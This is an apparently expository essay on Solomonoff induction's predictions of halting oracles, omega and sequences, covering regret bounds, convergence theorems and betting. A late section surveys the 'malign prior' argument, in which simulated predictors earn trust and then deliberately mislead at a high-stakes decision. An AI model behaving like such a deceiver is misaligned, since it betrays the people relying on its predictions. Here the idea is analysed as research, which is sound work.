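M can't escape this limit by mixing predictors together. Omega is random in the sense that Per Martin-Löf defined in the 1960s. Hutter and Muchnik (2007), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, give an equivalent definition in terms of M itself. For coin-tossing, a sequence is random if there is a constant c such that

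M(first n digits) ≤ c × 2^−n

for every n. M therefore never gets more than log₂ c bits ahead of a fair coin. The same holds for every computable predictor, with a different constant, because a predictor that got further and further ahead would pull M along with it by dominance. In the other direction, dominance keeps M from falling more than about 10 bits behind the coin. (The upper limit on M's success doesn't automatically apply to normalised M, which can give the true digits more probability and which no program can approximate from below.)

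For some versions of M, the probability of each new digit does not converge to one half. Hutter and Muchnik constructed a random sequence, α, that a program can approximate from below. Any random number with that property is the halting probability of some universal machine, so α is an omega.

They then built a predictor that spreads its probability evenly over all the numbers below α. A program can approximate the predictor's probabilities from below, because more numbers come into range as the estimate of α rises. When the next digit of α is 0, every number below α that shares α's earlier digits also has 0 as its next digit, so the predictor gives the 0 a probability of 1. When the next digit is 1, it gives the 1 a probability below one half.

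Mixing eight parts of this predictor with one part of an ordinary M produces another valid version of M. This version gives the correct digit a probability of at least two thirds whenever the next two digits of α are 0 followed by 1, which happens about a quarter of the time. Its losses on other digits cancel these gains, so it never gets more than a constant ahead of the coin. In 2007 Hutter and Muchnik left open whether some other version of M converges on every random sequence.

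M's probabilities have to approach one half on the sequence that Dai designed to defeat M, because M has no gains there to offset its losses. On omega, only M's total loss has to stay close to the coin's.

### Turning the oracle into an omega printer

Anyone with the halting oracle can use it to find omega's digits, one per question. Suppose we already know that omega begins 0.110 and want the next digit. We write a program that adds up the contributions of all the programs that stop, and that stops if the total ever exceeds 0.1101. We then ask the oracle whether our program stops. The next digit is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't.

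M can't predict a long series of these answers better than a coin flip would, apart from a constant advantage. This is consistent with the limit of about L bits, because each question has to contain the digits found so far. Each question is therefore about one bit longer than the last, and n questions of this kind need programs about n bits long. Someone who went through all the programs in order of length would find the same n bits of surprise, spread over roughly 2^n answers.

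How well M predicts a halting oracle depends heavily on what people ask it. If the limit is 20 bits, M's total loss stays below that for any fixed order of questions that a short program can generate. But a skilled questioner could cause most of that loss with the first few questions, while M might lose almost nothing for years on questions about programs that are familiar or finish quickly.

### Are the box's successes just luck?

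In the comments on Dai's *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, readers disagreed about how a Solomonoff agent would interpret a long run of correct answers. One argued that a person would conclude they had seen a halting oracle, while the agent would conclude only that something very improbable had happened. Another replied that every program that predicted a wrong answer would have dropped out of the mixture, leaving programs whose predictions matched the person's.

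We can largely judge how well M predicts the box's answers from the probability it gives the whole record. With a 500-bit code, M gives all 2,097,151 answers about programs of up to 20 bits a probability of at least 2^−530. Most of the 530 bits in that exponent come from the code, which M needs only once, and by the end M predicts nearly every answer before it arrives. A predictor that treated the answers as fair coin tosses would still give the next correct answer a probability of only 1/2, and would give the whole record 2^−2,097,151.

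Nothing in M explains why the box's behaviour matches the program with the correct count rather than one of the 2,097,151 other versions, so M has to learn those 21 bits from the answers. It will need more bits as the programs get longer. The surprises therefore never stop, but their total grows with the logarithm of the number of answers, so on average they become very rare when the questions go from shortest to longest.

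M treats the omega printer's digits much as it would treat coin tosses, and its total loss stays at about one bit per digit. A person who is convinced that the device prints omega can do no better, because she can't calculate the digits either. She might recognise the first few if mathematicians had already worked them out, but one of M's programs could contain those digits too. Neither she nor M could predict the later digits better than chance.

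## Can it use the box to predict other things?

Yudkowsky also claimed that AIXI would predict the rest of the world from the box's answers as well as any person could. This is easier than predicting the box. Once an answer has arrived, it is part of the observations, so a program can look it up and compute with it, even though no program could have worked out all the answers in advance.

The programs in the sum can look up the box's past answers even though they receive no input. Every program still in the sum has already printed those answers correctly, often because its random bits happened to contain them, and it can use those bits again when it prints something else.

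### Two orbs

Suppose two orbs take turns flashing binary digits. The first flashes the next digit of omega, and the second repeats it. No program can predict the first orb's digits better than coin flips by more than a constant, but a very short program can predict the second orb's digits perfectly.

Programs that copy the first orb need one random bit for each pair of digits, while programs that treat the orbs as unrelated need two. Each matching pair therefore doubles the weight of copying relative to unrelated tosses. If the code for copying is 20 bits longer, a mixture of the two hypotheses makes the following predictions.

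| Matching pairs so far | Weight of copying to unrelated tosses | Probability that the next pair matches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,048,576 | 50.0% |
| 10 | 1 to 1,024 | 50.05% |
| 15 | 1 to 32 | 51.5% |
| 20 | 1 to 1 | 75% |
| 25 | 32 to 1 | 98.5% |
| 30 | 1,024 to 1 | 99.95% |

The mixture loses one bit on every digit of the first orb. It loses only about 20 bits in total on the second orb, however long the orbs keep flashing.

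M doesn't need a hypothesis that generates omega to predict such agreement, though some readers of Yudkowsky's argument objected that without one it would treat the agreement as coincidence. The copying program contains nothing about omega, and it would work just as well if the first orb flashed coin tosses or the text of a novel. Its weight grows after every match because it assigned the match a probability of 1 and its rival assigned it one half.

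### A sheet of digits

In a 2011 discussion of the black box, one writer replaced the box with a sheet of paper bearing a 1,000-digit binary number. The aliens who sell it to us claim that the number is the beginning of omega, which they worked out with a halting oracle. We verify the first few digits quickly and a few more over the next couple of generations. The writer argued that people would come to trust the sheet, but that Solomonoff induction would still give the next digit a 50 per cent chance of being correct, however many we had verified, because omega is random.

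M can do better than 50 per cent, because its data already include the aliens' version of the next digit, and a short program can copy it. The 50 per cent figure would be about right for a predictor without the sheet, since the earlier digits of omega don't help to predict the later ones. Printing the sheet takes about 1,000 bits whether or not a program later copies from it, so those bits cancel, as the bits for the camera's noisy pixels did. The rest of the calculation is the same as for the orbs. If the code that finds the right digit on the sheet adds 50 bits, the probability of a match reaches 75 per cent after 50 successful checks and 99.95 per cent after 60.

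The writer's story includes only a handful of checks, and after five this mixture would still give a probability very close to 50 per cent. But if M had years of data about people, that data would include many documents whose later entries were as reliable as the early ones. The code for copying this sheet might then add far fewer than 50 bits. People who trust the sheet after five checks are relying on the same kind of experience.

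M can also give a high probability to all the remaining digits at once. A program that copies 60 digits and then starts tossing coins has to specify where to switch, so it starts with less weight than a program that copies the whole sheet. Dai's figure of 2^−100, for a box that keeps working on programs 100 bits longer, was so small because M had to predict answers that nobody had yet seen. Here the aliens have already handed over the digits, so M lost those bits earlier, when it had to predict the sheet.

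### Using one device to predict another

A program can also use one device's output to predict another's. Suppose Earth has both an omega printer and a halting box, and people ask the box about programs from shortest to longest. Once the printer has produced 20 digits, a program can wait for the running total for omega to reach the number those digits form, and then predict all 2,097,151 of the box's answers about programs of up to 20 bits.

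Without the printer, M has to learn equivalent information from the box itself, and the surprises never stop. If the printer supplies another digit each time the programs get one bit longer, a single program of perhaps 500 bits can predict every answer, losing bits only on the printer's digits.

The box could also help predict what people will do. Suppose other people have asked it about a thousand open conjectures, in each case whether a program that searches for a proof of the conjecture ever stops. When mathematicians announce that they have settled one of the conjectures, a program can look up the box's answer and predict whether they proved it or refuted it. The program can't predict the date of the announcement this way, because the box's answer doesn't include how long the search takes.

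### Why a limit on total loss is not enough

In one sense dominance is enough for Yudkowsky's claim, because it applies to the box and the rest of the world together. But it doesn't determine M's loss on the second orb, just as it didn't determine M's loss on the box's answers when no short program could generate the questions.

Suppose there are 1,000 pairs of digits and the copying program is 30 bits long. The program loses 1,000 bits, all on the first orb, so M loses at most 1,030 bits in total. This limit allows M to lose at most 30 bits on the second orb if it loses 1,000 on the first, but up to 130 if it loses only 900 on the first.

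Another program usually closes this gap. If some program can save 100 bits on the first orb's digits, a combined program can save the same 100 bits and also copy each digit to the second orb. M's limit relative to the combined program is then lower. The gap stays open only if M gains on the first orb in a way that no program can match, which is possible because M isn't computable. Hutter and Muchnik's special versions of M made such gains on some digits of omega and lost them again on others. The dominance proof doesn't rule out such losses on the second orb.

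A hybrid predictor could use M's own predictions for the first orb and copy the first orb to predict the second. If this hybrid were in the mixture, comparing M with it would repair the argument. Both would lose the same number of bits on the first orb, so those losses would cancel, and M could lose at most the length of the hybrid's code on the second orb. But the hybrid isn't in the mixture, because it needs M's predictions, and no program can compute these or, in general, approximate them from below.

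### The theorem about selected bits

Lattimore and colleagues closed the gap for normalised M by a different method. They proved that normalised M learns computable rules for part of a sequence. This theorem applies directly to the second orb, because the copying rule returns either a symbol or no prediction on every possible history.

An extension of the theorem requires the rule to give a result on histories that actually occur, but not on others, so it covers the omega printer and the halting box. The program that reads the printer's digits always gives an answer when they are true, but it would run forever if they were false and too high, waiting for a total that is never reached.

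The proof compares two groups of programs at a position where the rule specifies the next symbol. Programs in both groups print the true history, but those in the first group then print the right symbol, while those in the second print the wrong one and so break the rule for the first time. Because the rule is computable, we can add code that stops a program as soon as its output breaks the rule. Each program in the second group then prints a single finite string and stops. With a fixed amount of extra code to change the last symbol, it prints the correct string instead.

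The weight of the wrong group is therefore at most a constant times the weight of the programs that print exactly the correct string and then stop. As the string gets longer, these programs make up a smaller share of all the programs that print it, because they have to contain information about where to stop. One short program can print zeros forever, but a program that stops after exactly 7,391,846 zeros has to contain that number. The share shrinks to zero along every infinite sequence, so normalised M's probability for the wrong symbol also goes to zero.

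Lattimore and colleagues took the proof of that last step from an unpublished result by Steffen Lempp, Joseph Miller, Selwyn Ng and Dan Turetsky, which they cited as a private communication. Fifteen years later, Bauwens and Kuznetsov reported in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (2026) that they could find no public version. They used another method to prove limits on the errors, which imply convergence for every rule that gives a result on all possible histories. The extension that covers the omega printer still depends on the unpublished proof.

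### Why M can fail without normalisation

The argument above leaves out the probability M assigns to the sequence ending, and Lattimore and colleagues found a way to repeatedly make that probability large.

We first build a string whose continuations have almost no probability under M. Starting with an empty string and a threshold of, say, 2^−200, we run a program that approximates M from below. Whenever its estimate for one of the string's two continuations passes the threshold, we add the other symbol. Each addition rules out a continuation with at least 2^−200 of the probability, so we can add only finitely many symbols. M then gives each continuation of the final string at most 2^−200, and the two together at most 2^−199.

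The string has a much higher probability, because a short program can print it by following this recipe. If that program takes 115 bits, M gives the string a probability of at least 2^−115. The probability that any further symbol follows is then at most 2^−199 divided by 2^−115, or 2^−84. M assigns a probability of almost 1 to the sequence having ended, because the program that built the string prints it and then waits forever for an estimate that never passes the threshold.

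If we join many such strings, with thresholds that fall fast enough, we get an infinite sequence on which M's probability that the sequence continues at all comes arbitrarily close to zero. Lattimore and colleagues then doubled every bit, so that each even bit repeats the one before it. The programs that stall can be changed to stall between the two copies, so M's probability for the second copy falls short of 1 by at least a fixed amount infinitely often.

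The failure is limited because M's probability for the copied bit always stays above some positive constant. Bauwens and Kuznetsov, who define M more broadly as any prior of this kind that dominates all the others, think the failure occurs for some versions of M but not all. Normalising M removes the failure in any case, and the normalised predictions are no harder to approximate than M's.

### How quickly does normalised M learn?

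The 2011 theorem gave no rate of convergence. At each place where the rule names a symbol, M's error can be measured as the probability that normalised M gives to the wrong symbol. Lattimore and colleagues had left open whether the sum of these errors is at most proportional to the length of the rule, as it is when a program prints the whole sequence.

Bauwens and Kuznetsov proved that it does not. Even for simple rules such as "every second bit is 0" or "every second bit repeats the one before", no single limit on the total error holds for all sequences that follow the rule. For infinitely many lengths N, there is a string of N bits on which the errors add up to at least a constant times

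log N / (log log N)².

This expression grows very slowly, from about 1 for a million bits to just under 5 for 10^100 bits. The result shows that the two-hypothesis mixture in the table was more favorable than M itself can be on some sequences. Both hypotheses in that mixture gave the first orb's digits a probability of one half, so it had no gains there to offset.

The sum of the squared errors is finite. For a rule that takes k bits to write down, the sum is at most a constant times k⁴ × 4^k, which is about 2 × 10^17 times the constant when k is 20. M's error can therefore exceed 10 per cent only finitely often, but the limit on how often is a hundred times larger than the limit on the sum. Bauwens and Kuznetsov don't know whether a limit that grows more slowly than exponentially with k is possible.

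The exponential comes from the proof of the limit, which uses a game between two players. Alice gradually puts probability on continuations that break the rule, and Bob has to put enough probability on the histories that follow the rule to keep her share small. Neither can take back probability already assigned. Suppose Alice copies the rising estimates of M, and Bob has a computable strategy that always wins. Then Bob's probabilities form a member of M's mixture. M therefore gives every history at least about 2^−k times the probability Bob gives it, so M satisfies Bob's limit with an extra factor of about 2^k in each error.

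The limit is much better for online classification, in which a predictor repeatedly receives an input and predicts its label. Predicting the second orb is an example, where the first orb's digit is both the input and the label. If a k-bit program computes the labels within a fixed computable time limit, the sum of the squared errors is at most a constant times k³ (log k)⁴. The constant depends on the time limit. For a 20-bit program, k³ (log k)⁴ is about 3 million.

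Bauwens and Kuznetsov give the example of a classifier that separates black-and-white films from colour ones. The rule is simple, but any realistic model of which films people will submit would be extremely complicated. The ordinary convergence theorem gives a small limit on prediction error only if the inputs and the labels are both simple to describe, while Bauwens and Kuznetsov's limit depends only on the labels.

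Even here, the sum of the unsquared errors can exceed any fixed limit. The sum is bounded if we instead use a mixture whose programs receive the inputs and predict only the labels, like the mixture that received the questions put to the box.

### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

M has this difficulty because each of its hypotheses has to predict every observation. A person who trusts the sheet expects later checks to match it, but may have no view about what else will happen. In M, that expectation has to be part of a hypothesis that also predicts everything else.

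*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) allows hypotheses to leave things unspecified. An incomplete model is a set of probability distributions that contains every mixture of its members. For example, the model "the second orb repeats the first" is the set of all distributions in which the two orbs' digits always match. It includes distributions for every possible behaviour of the first orb, but doesn't assign probabilities to them. Economists call uncertainty without probabilities Knightian uncertainty.

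Kosoy proved that for any list of incomplete models, even an infinite one, some forecaster converges with probability one to every true model on the list. Even if the first orb were an opponent who saw each forecast before choosing a digit, the forecaster would still learn that the second orb copies the first. It would also learn to predict that pairs of digits a fixed distance in the future will match.

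The proof uses an imaginary betting market. Each model has gamblers who make money if the model is true and the forecasts disagree with it. At each step, the forecaster chooses probabilities at which the gamblers as a group make no net profit, and a fixed-point theorem guarantees that such probabilities exist. This limits how much any gambler can win. If the forecasts kept disagreeing with a true model, its gamblers would win without limit, so the forecasts must converge to the model.

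Kosoy's models can express more than the rules in the 2011 theorem. For example, one might specify only that the next number is odd, and another might describe a noisy sensor with three possible readings, each of which always has a probability of at least 10 per cent. (More recently, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) applies Knightian uncertainty to agents that choose the policy with the best guaranteed result.) Kosoy's theorem gives no rate, and Kosoy did not address how much computation the forecasts require. The theorem also concerns a forecaster built for the purpose, so it shows that a method of induction can have this guarantee, but not that M does.

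Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, stayed closer to Solomonoff's method and built a mixture that contains the hybrid predictor. The mixture's programs can toss coins and consult a reflective oracle, a device that answers questions about how likely other programs are to print a 1, including programs that consult the same device. Such a device would normally lead to a contradiction, by an argument like the one about H and D, but a reflective oracle avoids this by answering at random in borderline cases. A reflective oracle is different from a halting oracle, and an endless series of improving estimates can converge to a reflective oracle, as it can to M's predictions.

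Programs in this mixture can use the mixture's own predictions. So for any computable rule, the mixture contains a hybrid program that follows the rule where it applies and copies the mixture everywhere else. By dominance, the mixture's total log loss exceeds the hybrid's by at most the hybrid's length in bits, which is the rule's length plus a constant. The two losses are equal wherever the hybrid copies, so the same bound holds on just the symbols that the rule predicts, whatever the other symbols are.

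Kusum also covers rules that give only a range, such as "the probability of a 1 is between 60 and 70 per cent". If the true source's probabilities stay within the range, the mixture's predictions approach the range with probability one. The expected sum of their squared distances from the range is at most about 0.35 times the length of the rule plus a constant.

A range can shrink to a single number, so the result includes rules that predict with probabilities. Lattimore and colleagues had left such rules as an open problem for normalised M, and Kusum solves it only for the reflective mixture. This matters when the box is a good but imperfect guide to other events. If the box's answers match mathematicians' later verdicts nine times in ten, the 2011 theorem doesn't apply to M, although M's total loss still exceeds that of any computable predictor that uses the box by at most a fixed number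 of bits.

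## How are correct predictors separated from incorrect ones?

In 2010, Yudkowsky told Dai's readers that the human was "in there somewhere", and one of them replied that "many other, incorrect predictors" were in there too. AIXI would have to verify the human's predictions before adopting them, and the reader could not see how it would do so. The mixture does contain such predictors. Along with a forecaster who trusts the box, it includes a program that expects every answer to be "stops" and another that expects the box to give false answers on Tuesdays. Both programs have positive weight, and both are far shorter than any program that reasons as the forecaster does.

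M separates correct predictors from incorrect ones using only the updating rule from the example with four hypotheses, which adjusts each predictor's weight according to the probability it gave to what happened. M's own prediction, as Sterkenburg writes it out, is the average of all the predictors' predictions, weighted by their current weights. A predictor with a billionth of the total weight therefore has a billionth of the influence on M's prediction, even if its own predictions are sensible.

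### A forecaster against a coin

Suppose a program that forecasts as a person would has a weight of 2^−100, and the fair coin has a weight of 2^−20. The coin starts out about 10^24 times heavier. The forecaster assigns a probability of 99 per cent to each answer the box goes on to give. Each answer multiplies the forecaster's weight by 0.99 and the coin's by 0.5, so the ratio of the forecaster's weight to the coin's grows by a factor of 1.98. The table shows how a mixture of just these two would predict.

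| Answers so far | Forecaster's weight to the coin's | Probability given to the next right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1.2 × 10^24 | 50.0% |
| 70 | 1 to 2,069 | 50.02% |
| 78 | 1 to 8.8 | 55.0% |
| 80 | 1 to 2.2 | 65.2% |
| 82 | 1.8 to 1 | 81.2% |
| 85 | 13.6 to 1 | 95.6% |
| 90 | 414 to 1 | 98.9% |

For the first 70 answers, the mixture's predictions appear almost unchanged, although her weight relative to the coin's doubles with nearly every answer. Her weight passes the coin's at the 82nd answer, and by the 90th the mixture predicts almost exactly as she does.

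We can also calculate what the wrong predictors cost M. Her current weight divided by her starting weight equals the probability she gave to the whole record divided by the probability M gave to it. Taking logarithms gives

M's regret relative to her = log₂(current weight / starting weight).

Each bit M falls behind the human therefore doubles her weight. A weight that starts at 2^−100 can double at most 100 times before it reaches 1, so M can never fall more than 100 bits behind, which is the limit that dominance gave earlier. This is how M verifies the human's predictions. M loses bits whenever its other predictors do worse than she does, and those losses raise her weight.

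There are infinitely many wrong predictors, but their weights add up to less than one, so together they outweigh the correct predictor by a factor of at most 2^100. If none of them ever gave the right answer a probability above 50 per cent, the correct predictor would outweigh them all after 102 answers, only 20 more than it needed to outweigh the coin.

Some wrong predictors last much longer because they are only slightly wrong and so lose little per answer. If the right probability is 99 per cent, a program that always assigns 98 loses on average only 0.0045 bits more per answer than one that assigns 99. With a head start of 10 bits, it would stay ahead for about 2,200 answers, but relying on it throughout would add only about 10 bits of loss in total.

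A forecaster doesn't have to be infallible to win. When the box gives an answer that she had thought only 1 per cent likely, her weight drops by a factor of 50 relative to the coin's, and six more right answers restore it. Overconfidence is more serious. If she always says 99 per cent and is right four times out of five, she loses 1.34 bits per answer on average, which is worse than the coin, and her weight shrinks towards zero. M can still profit from what she knows. A copy of her that says 80 per cent wherever she says 99 would lose only 0.72 bits per answer, and its program is only slightly longer than hers. (A forecaster who was nearly always wrong would be just as useful, since one extra instruction could reverse her answers.)

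Another reader in the same discussion thought that a Solomonoff agent would correctly predict what the human was going to say and believe that she was mistaken. M does contain programs that predict her speech, and it tests them against what she says. It also contains programs that use her forecast as their prediction of the box's next answer, and it tests these against the box. If they keep doing better than the other programs, M gives her forecast a high probability. M has no belief about the box's answer apart from that probability, so it cannot also treat her as mistaken.

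### When no single predictor stays right

The forecaster in the example was always right. Suppose instead that Earth has two forecasters, Ann and Bea. Ann understands programs that search for numbers, and Bea understands programs that rewrite strings of symbols. Each is right 99 per cent of the time in her own field and 50 per cent of the time outside it. The first 1,000 questions are all in Ann's field, and the next 1,000 are all in Bea's.

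A mixture of only Ann and Bea does badly. By the 1,000th answer, Ann's weight is about 2^985 times Bea's, and Bea's weight takes another 1,000 answers to match it. Until then, the mixture keeps copying Ann and loses one bit per answer. Its total loss is about 1,014 bits, compared with 29 for a predictor that switched from Ann to Bea at the right moment.

M also contains a program that makes this change. The program contains both women's methods and an instruction to switch after answer 1,000. If each method takes 100 bits and the rest of the program takes 50, M's total loss is at most 250 + 29 = 279 bits.

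Each further switch makes the program longer, because the program has to state when the switch happens. A program can avoid listing the times by assuming a small, fixed chance of a switch at every answer, but this adds about as much log loss as the list would have added length. For 10,000 answers and two forecasters who take turns at being right, the added length or loss depends on the number of switches as follows.

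| Switches | Bits needed to state when they happen | Average per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 111 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 803 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 4,684 | 0.47 |
| 5,000 | 9,993 | 1.00 |

Always using the right forecaster saves 0.99 bits per answer compared with tossing a coin. About half of that saving is left with 1,000 switches. None is left with 5,000 irregular switches, and the theorem no longer guarantees that M gains anything from Ann and Bea. If the switches follow a rule, such as Ann on weekdays and Bea at weekends, a short program can contain the rule and the table does not apply.

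M cannot reasonably be expected to match whichever predictor turns out best at each step. One program always predicts 1 and another always predicts 0, so one of them is right at every toss of a coin, and M would have to predict the tosses perfectly to match it. The regret limit covers comparisons with any program that uses its own method to choose between forecasters, but not with someone who chooses after seeing the answer.

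### A mixture that never settles

A Bayesian mixture can go wrong in a more surprising way if every hypothesis on its list is false. Suppose a coin is fair, but the list has only two entries, one giving heads a probability of 75 per cent and the other 25 per cent. The entries start with equal weight, so the mixture initially gives heads the correct probability of 50 per cent. Each head then triples the weight of the first entry relative to the second, and each tail divides it by three, so the ratio of the weights depends only on the number of heads minus the number of tails.

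After 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, one side is typically ahead by about 80. The ratio between the weights of the two false hypotheses is then 3^80, or about 10^38 to 1, so the mixture puts almost all its weight on one of them. Eventually the other side takes the lead and almost all the weight moves to the other hypothesis, and these reversals continue forever. Over the 10,000 tosses the mixture loses about 12,000 bits, while a predictor that always gave heads a 50 per cent chance would have lost 10,000.

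Statisticians call this misspecification. One might expect M to suffer in the same way, because it has no true hypothesis about a halting oracle. In episode 14 of the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2022), Kosoy said that Bayesian methods generally have guarantees only for environments that match something in the prior, and that it is very hard to guarantee anything in an arbitrary environment. She was comparing these methods with her own approach, which guarantees an agent a minimum expected reward if the environment lies anywhere within a set of possibilities.

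M can't fall 2,000 bits behind a fair coin, because the fair coin is on its list. It also can't fall far behind any other simple rule that would have prevented the two-entry mixture's large losses. But the regret limit doesn't guarantee that M will find the truth or earn a good reward, which is the kind of guarantee Kosoy was discussing.

M may never settle on any hypothesis. As people ask the box about longer and longer programs, every hypothesis that gives a definite answer for all of them is eventually ruled out. M's losses still become rare, because the hypotheses that replace those ruled out gave the same answers about the shorter programs.

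The list includes M itself, which belongs to its own mixture. Its regret relative to itself is always zero, so by the formula above its weight never changes.

### Claims that nobody checks

M can update only on what it observes. The box's answer to a question is an observation, so M scores every predictor on how well it predicted that answer. If the box answers "never stops" and no one ever finds a proof, M gets no further observation that it could use to score predictors on whether the program really runs for ever.

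Suppose mathematicians could settle a certain kind of "never stops" answer by proof, but this would take so much work that they have never tried. Two predictors agree about everything except whether such a check would confirm the box's answer. The first gives a probability of 99 per cent and the second gives 1 per cent. The second predictor's program is 10 bits shorter, so it starts with 1,024 times the weight of the first, and this ratio stays the same as long as nobody checks. A mixture of the two would give the box a 1.1 per cent chance of passing its first check, even after a million unchecked answers.

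The mixture learns quickly once the checks begin. If the first check confirms the box's answer, the probability that the second will too is 9.6 per cent. After two confirmations, the probability of another is 89.7 per cent, and after three it is 98.9 per cent. Unchecked answers don't affect these probabilities, however many there are. Until the first check, the result depends entirely on the starting weights.

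The theorem does not help here, because it limits loss only on the observations that M receives. A predictor can make any prediction about a test that nobody carries out without incurring loss.

Choosing at random which answers to check helps separate correct predictors from incorrect ones. Suppose testers can check only 100 of 1,000 answers. A program that predicts the box will be right on the 100 chosen and wrong on the other 900 has to encode which 100 were chosen, which takes about 464 bits. A program that treats all 1,000 alike doesn't need those bits. So if the 100 checked answers are all correct, M should assign high probability to the other 900 being correct too.

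A lottery can't include answers that are impossible to check, and a short program can sometimes tell those answers from the checkable ones. Suppose the aliens' box runs each program for some enormous number of steps and answers "never stops" if the program is still running. The box would be right about every program that stops within any time humanity could wait, but it might be wrong about some that run longer. No one would discover any errors unless a proof settled one of those cases. Predicting the box's answers more accurately wouldn't help anyone find out whether those answers are true.

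### Predictors that are right until a certain date

In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the colour "grue" to show that past success alone is not enough to choose between predictions. A thing is grue if it is green and first examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The two descriptions differ only for emeralds not examined before that date.

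For any good predictor of the box, M also contains predictors that copy it up to some answer number T and then predict the opposite. Before T, each copy has the same record as the good predictor, so updating cannot separate them, and their relative weight depends only on their starting weights.

The rival has to specify where it switches, like a program that stops copying the aliens' sheet partway. Most numbers around a million take at least 20 bits to write down. If the instruction to switch takes another 10, the rival has about a billionth of the good predictor's weight, and M gives the rival's wrong answer a probability of about a billionth when answer T arrives. A round number like 2^1000 can be written in far fewer than 1,000 bits, so M gives a somewhat higher probability to a sudden change at that answer than at the ones on either side.

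For every possible time T, there is an incorrect predictor that matches the correct one until T and then gives a wrong answer, but together these predictors need not add much loss. Suppose the correct predictor is always certain and always right, and these incorrect ones start with a combined weight of one thousandth of its weight. Each is eliminated when its T arrives. Over an endless series of answers, they add a total loss of log₂(1.001), or about 0.0014 bits.

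Goodman would reply that "simple" depends on the language. Someone who grew up with "grue" would need to mention a date to explain "green", and some universal machines likewise have a shorter program for grue than for green. Sterkenburg reports that many regard the choice of machine as a main challenge to Solomonoff's theory. He notes that for a given string, one can choose a second machine to make the ratio between the string's probabilities under the two machines any value at all.

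Even a perversely chosen machine can't give late changes more weight in general. The weights add up to no more than one, so fewer than 1,000 dates can have a weight above a thousandth. Beyond some point every date has less than that, and the same holds for any other threshold above zero. No choice of machine can therefore make M give a high probability to a change at every answer forever, though it can do so for a particular date, such as next Tuesday.

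Sterkenburg also questions whether the preference for short programs matters, because M succeeds through dominance, and any positive weights are enough for dominance. Any positive weights do keep the loss from grue finite, but the size of that loss depends on the weights. If the good predictor had a weight of 2^−1000 and its late-changing rivals had nearly all the rest, they could add 1,000 bits to M's loss.

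The regret limit also holds when the rivals start with much more weight than the good predictor. Suppose again that the good predictor is certain and right every time, and that its starting weight is 2^−100. M can then lose at most 100 bits in total, which limits how often it can predict badly.

| Probability M gives to the right answer | Bits lost each time | Most times this can happen |
|---|---|---|
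| 50% | 1 | 100 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 30 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 15 |
| One in a million | 19.9 | 5 |

The limits are not additional to one another, since all the losses come out of the same 100 bits. But the timing is still open, so the fifth terrible prediction might come after a billion years of nearly perfect ones. Log loss also counts every answer equally, while some answers matter far more than others to the people who rely on them. (In a bet that Dai constructed from busy beaver numbers, rivals of this kind cost M money.)

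### Could a predictor deviate on purpose?

In 2016 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, argued that some of M's predictors might be correct only until an important decision depends on them. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets out the argument in detail. Some short programs simulate whole universes, and intelligent life may evolve in them. The inhabitants might work out that their universe is a simple program and that people elsewhere make decisions with M. They could then make part of their universe print what those people observe, so that their program gains weight by predicting well, and give a false prediction when an important decision depends on it. Xu guesses that such a universe takes only 10 to 1,000 bytes to specify.

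An obvious objection is that a program that turns against its user must be longer than one that doesn't, just as a program that predicts grue emeralds must be longer than one that predicts green ones. Xu replies that nobody has to write the change into the program, because the simulated beings decide on it themselves.

It is disputed whether beings inside a program could carry out the plan. A critic commenting on *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* pointed out that they can't observe which of the program's events produce output. With 80 output instructions and three possibilities for each, there would be 3^80 equally likely arrangements. Christiano answered that the beings could send their message through many channels at once, and that a program which reads out a particular camera on Earth also has to find its channel.

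The blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, raised a different difficulty. M is uncomputable, so beings inside a program can't simulate anyone who uses it. One commenter thought a rough understanding of the user would be enough, since an expert can guess which advisers a government will trust without simulating that government. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, holds that Solomonoff induction isn't essential to the malign prior argument.

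Wyeth (2025), formerly a sceptic, writes in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* that the argument might work. M has no built-in assumption that its user is a thinking being, so a program needs extra bits to distinguish that user's observations from those at, say, the inside of a star. A program containing simulators who care only about decision-makers can omit many of these bits. Wyeth still guesses that M is not malign in practice. The simulators would need a simple universe, early evolution and a great deal of computing power, and their interventions would have to become rare, because only a few moments have short descriptions.

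One of Wyeth's commenters argued that the limit on M's errors removes the danger. Another replied that a deceiver who predicts well nearly all the time stays far below the limit and can wait indefinitely, or can give false predictions about options that people are unlikely to choose. The second commenter is right that the theorem allows both. Each false prediction that M observes lowers the deceiver's weight, but the theorem doesn't prevent the first one from coming at the worst possible time, and it doesn't cover predictions that nobody tests.

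LessWrong's index *Malign Prior Arguments*, last edited in February 2026, lists nothing later than Wyeth's post. The remaining disagreement is mainly about whether simulated deceivers would start with more weight than honest predictors of the same observations. Xu offers only rough guesses, and Wyeth finds it unclear which of the two would need more bits.

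## Does equal prediction mean equally good bets?

The limit on M's regret counts bits, but people use predictions to choose between options, and the value of a choice depends on the stakes. Two predictors can be almost level in bits and still make opposite bets every time. Dai showed this in June 2009 with a guessing game, and a forum post of 2011 compared his game with two others in which M is safe. In each game, a computable person and a player who uses normalised M face the same sequence of bits, which may be uncomputable. (From here on, "M bets" is short for "a player who uses M's probabilities bets".)

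### Three games

In the first game, each player states a probability that the next bit is 1 and scores the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual bit. This score is log loss with the sign reversed. If a program of L bits can play as the person does, M finishes at most L points behind her.

In the second game, both players start with the same sum of money and may bet any part of it on 0 or 1 at even odds, but they can't go into debt. Suppose the person has $100 and gives 1 a probability of 75 per cent. She puts $75 on 1 and $25 on 0. Money on the right symbol doubles and the rest is lost, so she ends the round with $150 if the bit is 1 and $50 if it is 0. If she always splits her money this way, each round multiplies it by twice the probability she gave to the actual bit. After n rounds, each dollar she started with has become 2^n × p dollars, where p is the probability she gave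 to the whole string.

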